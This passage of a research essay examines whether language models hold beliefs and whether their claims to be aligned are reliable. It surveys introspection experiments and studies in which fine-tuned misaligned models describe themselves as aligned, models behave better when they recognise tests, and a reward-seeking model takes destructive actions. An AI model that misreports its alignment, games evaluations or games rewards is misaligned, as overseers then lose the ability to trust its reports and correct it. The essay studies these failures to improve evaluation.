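Unlike the agents in these theorems, a language model has no axioms chosen by a designer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another, until its answers are good enough. Researchers then have to find out by experiment whether the model has beliefs and, if it does, which principles they obey.

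### Whether a language model has beliefs

The simplest definition of belief depends only on what a model says. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition of this kind, close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, in which a model believes p if it consistently says p, or something to the same effect, when asked directly. A developer could then make □A true by training a model to answer "yes" whenever someone asks whether it is aligned, regardless of what else the model does.

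Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence. The marks should be mostly correct where we expect the model to know the answer (accuracy). They should respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased (coherence). The same method of reading the marks should work across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic (uniformity). The marks should also affect what the model says (use), which *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes testing by altering the mark and checking for a systematic change in behaviour. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

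Researchers usually look for such marks with *probes*. A probe is a small program that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a sentence, to predict whether the model represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that one team had trained its probes only on sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When they added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness across 16 models. Probes that sort sentences into true and false partly tracked truth, but also picked up features that merely accompany it. Probes with more than two categories did much better.

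A probe for A would be hard to check. Herrmann and Levinstein measure accuracy only on settled facts, because nobody knows which answers to count as correct on a disputed question. Whether an advanced system is aligned is likely to be disputed, so researchers would have to calibrate the probe on geography and arithmetic, then assume that it also reads A correctly.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer beliefs from behaviour, but they require more than consistent assertion. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (where players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They put 16 questions to the model about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the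 patient or accept a bet. If the model has a belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

> log-odds of a yes to question j = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ > 0.

The constants depend on the question but not on the case. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, any pattern of answers would pass the test, since one real number can encode any pattern.

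For the most capable models, the value of z inferred from some answers ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for less capable models. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two areas and tested it in the third.

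This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to these models helps predict their behaviour, although Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all the evidence and still deny that the models believe anything. They asked only about patients, players and experiments, and nobody has yet shown that a single number predicts what a model says and does about its own alignment.

### Whose belief it is

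□A means that a single believer believes A, but a company may run the same weights in a million conversations at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for the believer. It could be the model (the weights and architecture), a *virtual instance* (the model as it runs in a single conversation), or a persona (the character that the model adopts).

David Chalmers rejects the model because its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit one coherent set of beliefs. He prefers the *thread*, which lasts through a conversation even if the company switches models halfway. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts that long. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and he thinks too little besides the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also retrieves the results of its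 earlier internal computations. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions to predict the next token. They defend the virtual instance, along with two views that involve the persona.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Different instances of the same weights therefore share many beliefs but can disagree.

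If the believer is the model, it may believe A in one conversation and ¬A in another, which violates axiom D. If the believer is the instance, D may hold, but □A then applies only to that instance's conversation. The meaning of A also has to change with the believer. Beckmann and Butlin describe *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. Evidence that the usual assistant persona is aligned, and believes itself to be, doesn't show that this holds for other personas the same weights can produce.

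### Consistency and inference

Axiom K and necessitation together make a believer accept every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a small part of this with 350 families of questions, each containing an original and several reformulations. One reformulation is contraposition, which turns "if it is aligned, it accepts audits" into "if it does not accept audits, it is not aligned".

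| Model | Correct on the original | Consistent across the family | Consistent under contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
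| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

A model can thus answer almost every original question correctly and still contradict itself in two families out of five. The models had little trouble with conjunctions. When the researchers replaced "not both" with "not the one or not the other", Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% for consistency and every other model scored 100%.

These still count as failures under threshold belief, which requires anyone who believes p to believe whatever follows from p alone. The probabilistic version of Payor's lemma also relies on this rule. For example, a sentence and its contrapositive follow from each other, so they should have the same probability.

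The fault may lie in a model's answers rather than its beliefs, since on Smolin and Wilder's account any single answer is only a noisy sign of what the model believes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not". A model might therefore respond differently to "Are you unsafe?" and "Are you not safe?". The same paper cites a more worrying result from Elkins and Chun (2026), who found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

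*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to testing axiom D. The model gets the same premises in two separate queries, one about whether a conclusion follows and the other about whether its negation follows. If the premises are consistent, a model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. The same method would work for A, with the evidence about the system as the premises.

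No experiment could fully confirm that a model satisfies necessitation, because a logic has infinitely many theorems and most are too long for any model to read. Reading the box as implicit belief avoids this problem, because the model then counts as believing everything that follows from what it accepts. But if we take GPT-5.4's answers as the sentences it accepts, a single contradiction among them, even on an unrelated subject, means that it implicitly believes everything, including both A and ¬A. The implicit reading therefore works only if the model's answers are all consistent with one another, or if someone first decides which answers to ignore.

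### Knowledge and true belief

Axiom T holds for knowledge by definition, so experiments can only help determine which of a model's beliefs count as knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be *reasonable* given the evidence, instead of accurate. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success, but they grant that reasonableness has more philosophical appeal, since developers control a model's training data and prompts and could trick it into false beliefs. For example, a model that had read thousands of documents describing it as aligned might reasonably believe A, but that belief would not be knowledge if the documents were wrong.

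A model might also have information that its apparent beliefs leave out. Smolin and Wilder checked for this by testing whether a model's decisions still carried information about the right answer after they accounted for z. For capable models, they usually found little remaining information. A system would fail this check if we inferred from its answers that it believed A, but its decisions to hide files from reviewers tracked whether it was in fact misaligned. The check compares decisions with the truth, so running it on A would require a collection of systems whose alignment the researchers already knew.

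### Whether a model knows what it believes

Axiom 4 requires a system that believes A to believe that it believes A. The experiments closest to testing this are about introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection by *concept injection*. He obtained a pattern for a concept, such as "all caps", by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on text in capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he chose the right layer and strength.

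Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That causal influence must be internal, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred it from reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of turning the state directly into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same conditions and favours the view that models process information about their internal states before reporting on them, but its evidence for the last condition is also indirect.

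In another experiment, Lindsey forced the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model evidently used its earlier activations to answer. The experiment also shows how someone could give a model a false belief about its own intentions.

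Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment on models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 38.2% for Gemma 3 27B over 500 concepts. The rate varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well on garlic and thunderstorms, for example, but never detected irony or mirrors.

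*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The models also often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

Detection rates depend heavily on how a model has learned to talk about itself. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a result in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In the paper's own experiments, signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and faded before the model produced an answer. Giving Llama 70B a document that supported the idea of introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a Qwen model showed the opposite effect.

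Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would do well on the original test without representing anything about itself.

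They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for such access mixed.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the clearest failure. The researchers gave a model an internal "pain state" that changed its behaviour. They could still read the state from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model's reports hardly differed from those in matched controls, with a largest excess of 2.2 percentage points.

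If we treat an injected concept as a stand-in for a belief, a model that correctly reports the concept does something like axiom 4, since it reports a state it has, and a model that correctly answers "no" in a control trial does something like axiom 5, since it reports that it lacks the state. By this comparison, current models do badly on axiom 4 and well on axiom 5, though a model that always says no would do equally well on axiom 5.

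But a concept is not a belief, and a system can satisfy axiom 4 without inspecting its activations. Singh and colleagues mention the philosophical view that people answer "do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. A model that answers "do you believe you are aligned?" by considering whether it is aligned will usually give matching answers. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this works for ordinary topics. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all of them.

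Axiom 4 is therefore most plausible for beliefs that a model can reach by thinking about the question. It is least plausible for states that guide behaviour without entering that thinking, as the pain state did. Löb's theorem needs axiom 4 for every sentence, so it is a poor guide to a system with such states. Payor's lemma doesn't need the axiom, but the system still has to draw the required inferences.

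### What a model can represent about itself

Any current language model can read and discuss "you do not believe this sentence", so it can handle self-reference in text. The theorems also require "believe" in that sentence to refer to what the system actually believes. In the formal work, the designer ensures this by defining the box in terms of the system's code.

Singh and colleagues compare the problem to *reflection* in programming. Every program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its activations, and they ask whether it ever also represents those activations and acts on the representations. Accurate self-prediction isn't enough to show that it does. They cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside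 model did, but only after special training, and it may have done so by running through what it would say. In another experiment they cite, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give random weights to different factors in a decision. The models then reported the weights accurately, but they may have relied on stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report low-level signals in their own activations, using a task where the researchers can verify what causes the reports. It shows that models can learn some reflection of this kind, but leaves open whether they have privileged access to themselves without such training. For now, a model's statement "I believe that I am aligned" may be accurate in the same way as "I am a transformer", which Lindsey notes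 a model can say because it was trained to, without examining its architecture.

### Theorems that are said to rule out verified alignment

Some authors argue that nobody could verify a system's alignment even in principle. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for *every* program whether it has such a property.

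To see why, suppose a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it is aligned, and suppose that a program that never outputs anything does not count as aligned. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, ignores the result and then behaves exactly like some aligned program. If M halts on i, the new program is aligned. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it isn't aligned. We could therefore use the verifier to decide whether M halts on i, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M and i. If a program that never outputs anything does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned program in place of the aligned one.

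*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also illustrates the program that defeats the verifier. The program runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This is the design A ↔ ¬□A with a verifier in place of a search for proofs. A verifier that always gives an answer is bound to be wrong about this program, but it can avoid error if it is allowed to answer "I don't know".

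Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about *arbitrary* programs. We can still prove things about particular programs, and even about infinitely many programs if they are built in a suitable way. For example, suppose a computable judge accepts or rejects each output, and we know one acceptable output for every input. If a model always halts, we can add a filter that replaces each rejected output with the acceptable one for that input. The judge then provably accepts every output of the filtered system. The difficulty is in writing the judge, since nobody can yet write a program that recognises what users intend. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never halt, so Melo and colleagues want a built-in limit on its number of steps.

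With such a limit and inputs of fixed length, one could in principle check every input, but in practice there are far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. For a particular deployed model, then, the amount of computation needed and the lack of a specification are more serious obstacles than Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search can settle questions about a single fixed, finite system. He argues that this isn't enough, because a system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many others. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure. But this theorem, like Rice's, doesn't rule out proofs in particular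 cases.

His main new result is that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification will keep it safe. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, looks correct. He then concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this doesn't follow.

As a counterexample, consider programs that answer three questions: whether they accept chocolate, whether updates should preserve that answer, and what their version number is. Each update keeps the second answer and adds one to the version number. It also keeps the first answer if the second is yes, and otherwise changes the first to no. These updates meet the conditions of the theorem because they spoil some good programs and don't repair a program that never answers. No algorithm can predict their effect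 on every program, since some programs run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever answer. But if we start with a program that answers yes to the first two questions and 1 to the third, a short induction proves that every later version accepts chocolate, even though the version number keeps changing.

This program shows that undecidability in general doesn't prevent proof in a particular case, though it isn't generally intelligent and a real agent's updates would be far harder to reason about. Payor's Bot 2 relies on the same fact by accepting only successors that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts requiring code to carry its own proof as a sacrifice, since it restricts how a system may change. That seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion than the impossibility he claims.

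Majumdar's *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to generative models, though not to alignment. Majumdar concludes that no such system can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The argument assumes that the system's reasoning is a consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list. Consistency is the doubtful assumption for a language model. If we take GPT-5.4's answers as axioms, the resulting theory is inconsistent, so his conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem is correct, but Majumdar doesn't show that any trained model meets its conditions.

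### A false description or an ideal

*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a research note, argues that the logic doesn't describe trained models. A language model is not a formal theory, so asking whether it is consistent has no exact meaning, and Gödel's theorems apply to it only to the extent that it operates as a theorem prover.

The other response is that the logic describes an ideal that capable reasoners approach, much as economists describe ideal traders. The best evidence for this comes from Smolin and Wilder, whose models behaved more coherently as general capability increased. When a choice looked like a bet, weaker models often required a stronger belief before they would act, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports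 little exact coherence inside models but defends formal coherence as a standard for measuring them and studying how they depart from it.

The trend varies by model. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini became much more consistent, but GPT-5.4 became less accurate and its consistency didn't change. The older and smaller o4-mini beat both.

Smolin and Wilder's models behave increasingly as if they had a degree of belief and acted once it passed a threshold. This supports threshold belief as the ideal that models are approaching, and for threshold belief K fails and Löb's theorem doesn't hold even for a perfect reasoner. It doesn't support GL or KD45 as descriptions of what capable models will become. Probabilistic results, such as Payor's lemma for threshold belief and the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, are therefore the most likely to apply, but they have their own assumptions, which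 no experiment has tested.

A theorem may also be useless for a model that satisfies its axioms only approximately. If a model drew each inference correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get through all twelve lines of Löb's proof about 78% of the time and the six lines of Payor's about 89% of the time. But if an agent acts only on proofs that a proof checker accepts, the logic of provability describes the checker's theory exactly, even if the model that searches for the proofs is incoherent. The Löbian obstacle then applies to whatever the agent tries to prove about its successors.

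Finally, any pressure towards coherence probably depends on feedback. Trainers can mark a model's answers as wrong when it misjudges patients or Werewolf players, but a false belief in A may never produce an answer that anyone can mark as wrong. Training could therefore leave that belief in place while making the beliefs around it more consistent. The misaligned system in the two-world model is the extreme case, since it satisfies every axiom of KD45 and is still wrong about its own alignment.

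## Testing what a model says about its own alignment

Trainers may never get to mark a false belief in A as wrong, but researchers can compare a model's behavior with its statements about its alignment, without first deciding whether it has beliefs. If we replace □A with "the model reports that it is aligned", reliability becomes the claim that such reports are true, and we can measure how often they are.

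A model that never comments on its alignment automatically satisfies □A → A, so counting the models that satisfy it would be misleading. The useful figure is the share of models claiming to be aligned that actually are.

### Setting up the comparison

The test needs a measure of A that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. A common method is to ask the model several hundred provocative questions and have another model score the answers for harm. A then means something like "this model rarely gives harmful answers", which is much narrower than pursuing the goals its developers intend. The result also depends on how many times the model is asked each question, since a model that answers harmlessly once may answer harmfully on one of its next nine attempts.

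Researchers then ask the model about itself in several formats, because the answer can change with the wording. They need models that behave differently from one another, so they usually *fine-tune* some to misbehave by training them further on a small set of examples.

Evaluators also have to check whether the model is only repeating its training text. A model trained on the sentence "this assistant is aligned" thousands of times may say the same thing however it behaves. To test for this, evaluators can vary the training text and the behavior separately. For example, they can compare two models that were trained on the same descriptions of themselves but behave differently. If the models' reports differ in the same way as their behavior, the reports carry information about behavior, but if the reports match, they probably come from the text.

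### Misaligned models that say so

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe habits they learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models, for instance, to write insecure code or make risky decisions. According to Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, the models could later describe these habits without any examples in the prompt.

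Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether the same is true of emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they tried to reverse the effect by training the resulting models on correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, they had 15 models to compare.

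To measure conduct, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts ten times and kept only the most harmful answer to each prompt. They collected self-reports in four formats. In the first three, the model chose between two labels, gave a number, or answered on a rating scale. In the fourth, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait such as "harmful" or "harmless". The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

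| Models | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After wrong, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Models that behaved more harmfully generally rated themselves as more harmful. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and conduct was 0.79, where 1 would mean both put the models in the same order. But all 15 descend from three closely related models, so they are not 15 independent tests. A rank correlation can also be high when models understate how harmful they are. In the third row, the trivia models described themselves as almost harmless after the second round of training, but their worst answers were still quite harmful. Most of this gap came from the two smaller model sizes.

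Wrong trivia answers don't describe the model's character, so the models can't have copied their self-ratings from the fine-tuning data. They may not have examined themselves either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, suggest a simpler mechanism: training a model to give bad advice may strengthen a malicious character it learned from its original training text, and the model then answers as that character would when asked whether it is misaligned. Its report would be correct, but only because the same character happens to produce both the harmful answers and the self-description.

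### Misaligned models that claim to be aligned

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and found that what the resulting models said about their own alignment differed from how they behaved. They showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. To measure conduct, they counted how many of 350 questions drew a clearly harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

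The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time and gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, yet gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. In a smaller replication with Llama 3.1 70B, the six datasets fell into the same two groups, though less sharply.

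The models that claimed to be aligned when asked which description fitted them did not do so in every format. On the graded self-assessment that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, they scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model. A developer who compared graded ratings from before and after fine-tuning would therefore have noticed a change that they would have missed by asking only which description fitted.

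In another test, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented one, where one of the two was harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14% when it was harmful. The researchers take this as further evidence that the model disowns its harmful answers. However, the test adds little to the first, because a model that simply picks the safer-looking answer would produce the same pattern without recognising its own.

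Self-ratings can also change without any change in conduct. The researchers trained some models to claim consciousness before giving them the harmful data. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models that had received only the harmful data, but their answers were about equally harmful.

### The same words with different conduct

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to holding the text fixed while varying the conduct. During *midtraining*, a stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant, they trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of invented documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships. The dispatchers follow a charter, which favours crews that have had less work and never mentions price.

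The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples of the task itself. In one version, the crew required by the charter was always the cheapest, so the examples didn't reveal which rule the dispatcher was following. When the researchers tested this model on cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In the other version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

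In conversation, the two models were almost indistinguishable. They knew the charter equally well, and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. If we let A be "this model puts the charter before profit", both models reported A and only one report was true. The reports had followed the documents. (Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and an invented shipping office is a long way from the situations that worry developers.)

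Baines and colleagues compare this with a model that Richard Qi and colleagues trained to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but in chat tests nobody could tell it apart from an ordinary one. A developer who tests a model only by talking to it would miss both cases.

Researchers at OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and found that its honesty in alignment evaluations depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. Measured conduct can also be unreliable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI notes that recognising tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. If a misaligned model claims to be aligned and behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its report will match its measured conduct, so comparing them would wrongly confirm the report.

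### How often the claim is true

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 800 are aligned and 200 are not. At first, 90% of the aligned models and 20% of the misaligned ones claim to be aligned. Then the developers train every model to describe itself as aligned, without changing how any of them otherwise behaves. Now 98% of the aligned models and 95% of the misaligned ones make the claim.

| | Before: claims alignment | Before: does not | After: claims alignment | After: does not |
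|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 720 | 80 | 784 | 16 |
| Misaligned | 40 | 160 | 190 | 10 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 974 | 26 |
| Share aligned | 95% | 33% | 80% | 62% |

Before the training, 720 of the 760 claims are true, or 95%. Afterwards, 784 of 974 are true, or 80%. That still sounds respectable, but 80% of all the models are aligned, so someone who hears the claim learns almost nothing. The general formula is

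> share of claims that are true = ap / (ap + m(1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of models that are aligned, a is the rate at which aligned models make the claim, and m is the rate at which misaligned models make it. If a and m are equal, the formula reduces to p.

The proportion p matters as much as the models' honesty. If only 200 of the 1,000 models were aligned and the rates stayed the same, 53% of the claims would be true before the training and 21% after it. An experiment can at best estimate a and m, not p, because the researchers decide how many misaligned models to make. In the experiment on Qwen, three of the six misaligned models consistently chose the aligned description, which would put m at one half. But those six datasets aren't a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, and for models that deliberately hide their misalignment, m could be close to 1.

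A correct report is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned. After the training, 784 models truthfully say that they are aligned, but nearly all of them would have said so even if they had been misaligned. To learn something from a report, we need to know that the model would probably have answered differently if it were misaligned. Establishing this requires a comparison with similar models that misbehave, and checking a single model's report against its conduct isn't enough.

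When a model doesn't make the claim, that is evidence of misalignment both before and after the training. Of the models that don't make it, 67% are misaligned before the training and 38% afterwards, compared with 20% of all the models. But the training reduces the number of models that don't make the claim from 240 to 26, and the number of misaligned models among them from 160 to 10. Developers who train a model to affirm its own alignment therefore lose most of this evidence.

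### Whether a description can make itself true

So far we have treated a model's alignment as a fact that its reports get right or wrong, but descriptions of AI systems might also affect how aligned those systems are. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested this in a March 2025 online forum post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Language models learn from a lot of text predicting that powerful AI systems will have bad goals. Turner hypothesizes that learning to predict such text makes a model more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

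Some readers objected that a capable system would work out deception for itself, so keeping it ignorant would not help for long. Turner replied that he is worried that training on sentences like "AI deceives" strengthens whatever in the model produces deception, not that models will find out that deception exists. One reader accepted this for near-term models but doubted that the initial effect would matter much after many rounds of self-improvement. Turner later told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

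Some earlier evidence supported a narrower effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment on *reward hacking*, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its trainers grade it. Documents stating that language models often do this made models do it more, and documents stating the opposite made them do it less.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test that began with a model's earliest training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AI systems choosing misaligned actions in one case and aligned actions in the other.

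The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The first column gives results for scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. The second gives results for scenarios from textbooks, which no synthetic documents matched.

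| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices, as Turner's hypothesis predicts. Adding stories about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on new ones. The researchers trained each model only once, so a difference of six points might be due to chance. Adding documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not describe.

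However, these experiments measure something closer to self-report than to behavior. The model picks an answer to a question about what it would do, and Tice and colleagues describe this as measuring how it predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. The dispatch experiment showed that a model's words can stay the same while its actions change. To measure behavior, we would need to watch the models act, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are too weak for realistic tests of this kind.

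It is also unclear whether a *belief* causes the model's aligned behavior. The documents may lead a model to expect that it will act in aligned ways, and this expectation may then guide its choices. Or the model may simply imitate what it has read. Baines and colleagues have some evidence for imitation. They left two of the charter's clauses out of the task examples, so that the model could learn them only from the documents. The model followed these clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples for those clauses with general descriptions.

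### What survives later training

After a model's first training, developers train it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant before releasing it. This later training could either erase the effect or build on it.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI then made misaligned choices 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on extra stories about *misaligned* AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. But the harm persisted in some versions that added the misaligned documents only near the end of initial training.

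The forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* reports that after further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data, the models drifted back towards their earlier rates of misalignment. Models trained on mostly negative accounts of AI became more misaligned, while those trained on only positive accounts became less so. If this holds for larger models, a developer could undo some of a model's safety training by accident.

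Results on more capable models are less favourable to the hypothesis. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the method of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini. The misaligned documents made the model less aligned in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Baines and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence. Some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

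Descriptions seem to work best together with matching examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits that Gemini supposedly has, then on conversations in which it shows them. The team found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

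*Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that this kind of training might create failures that are harder to notice, though its author calls the evidence weak. The danger would be greatest for a model that could remember its training documents in detail and reason about them later.

### Why this is not Löb's theorem

If reading about aligned AI improves a model's conduct by changing what the model believes about itself, then believing A would help to make A true. This resembles the assumption of Löb's theorem, but the theorem requires the system's own theory to *prove* □A → A. A model in these experiments doesn't have to prove anything about how its beliefs affect its choices, or even know that they do. The researchers discover the link from outside, by comparing models.

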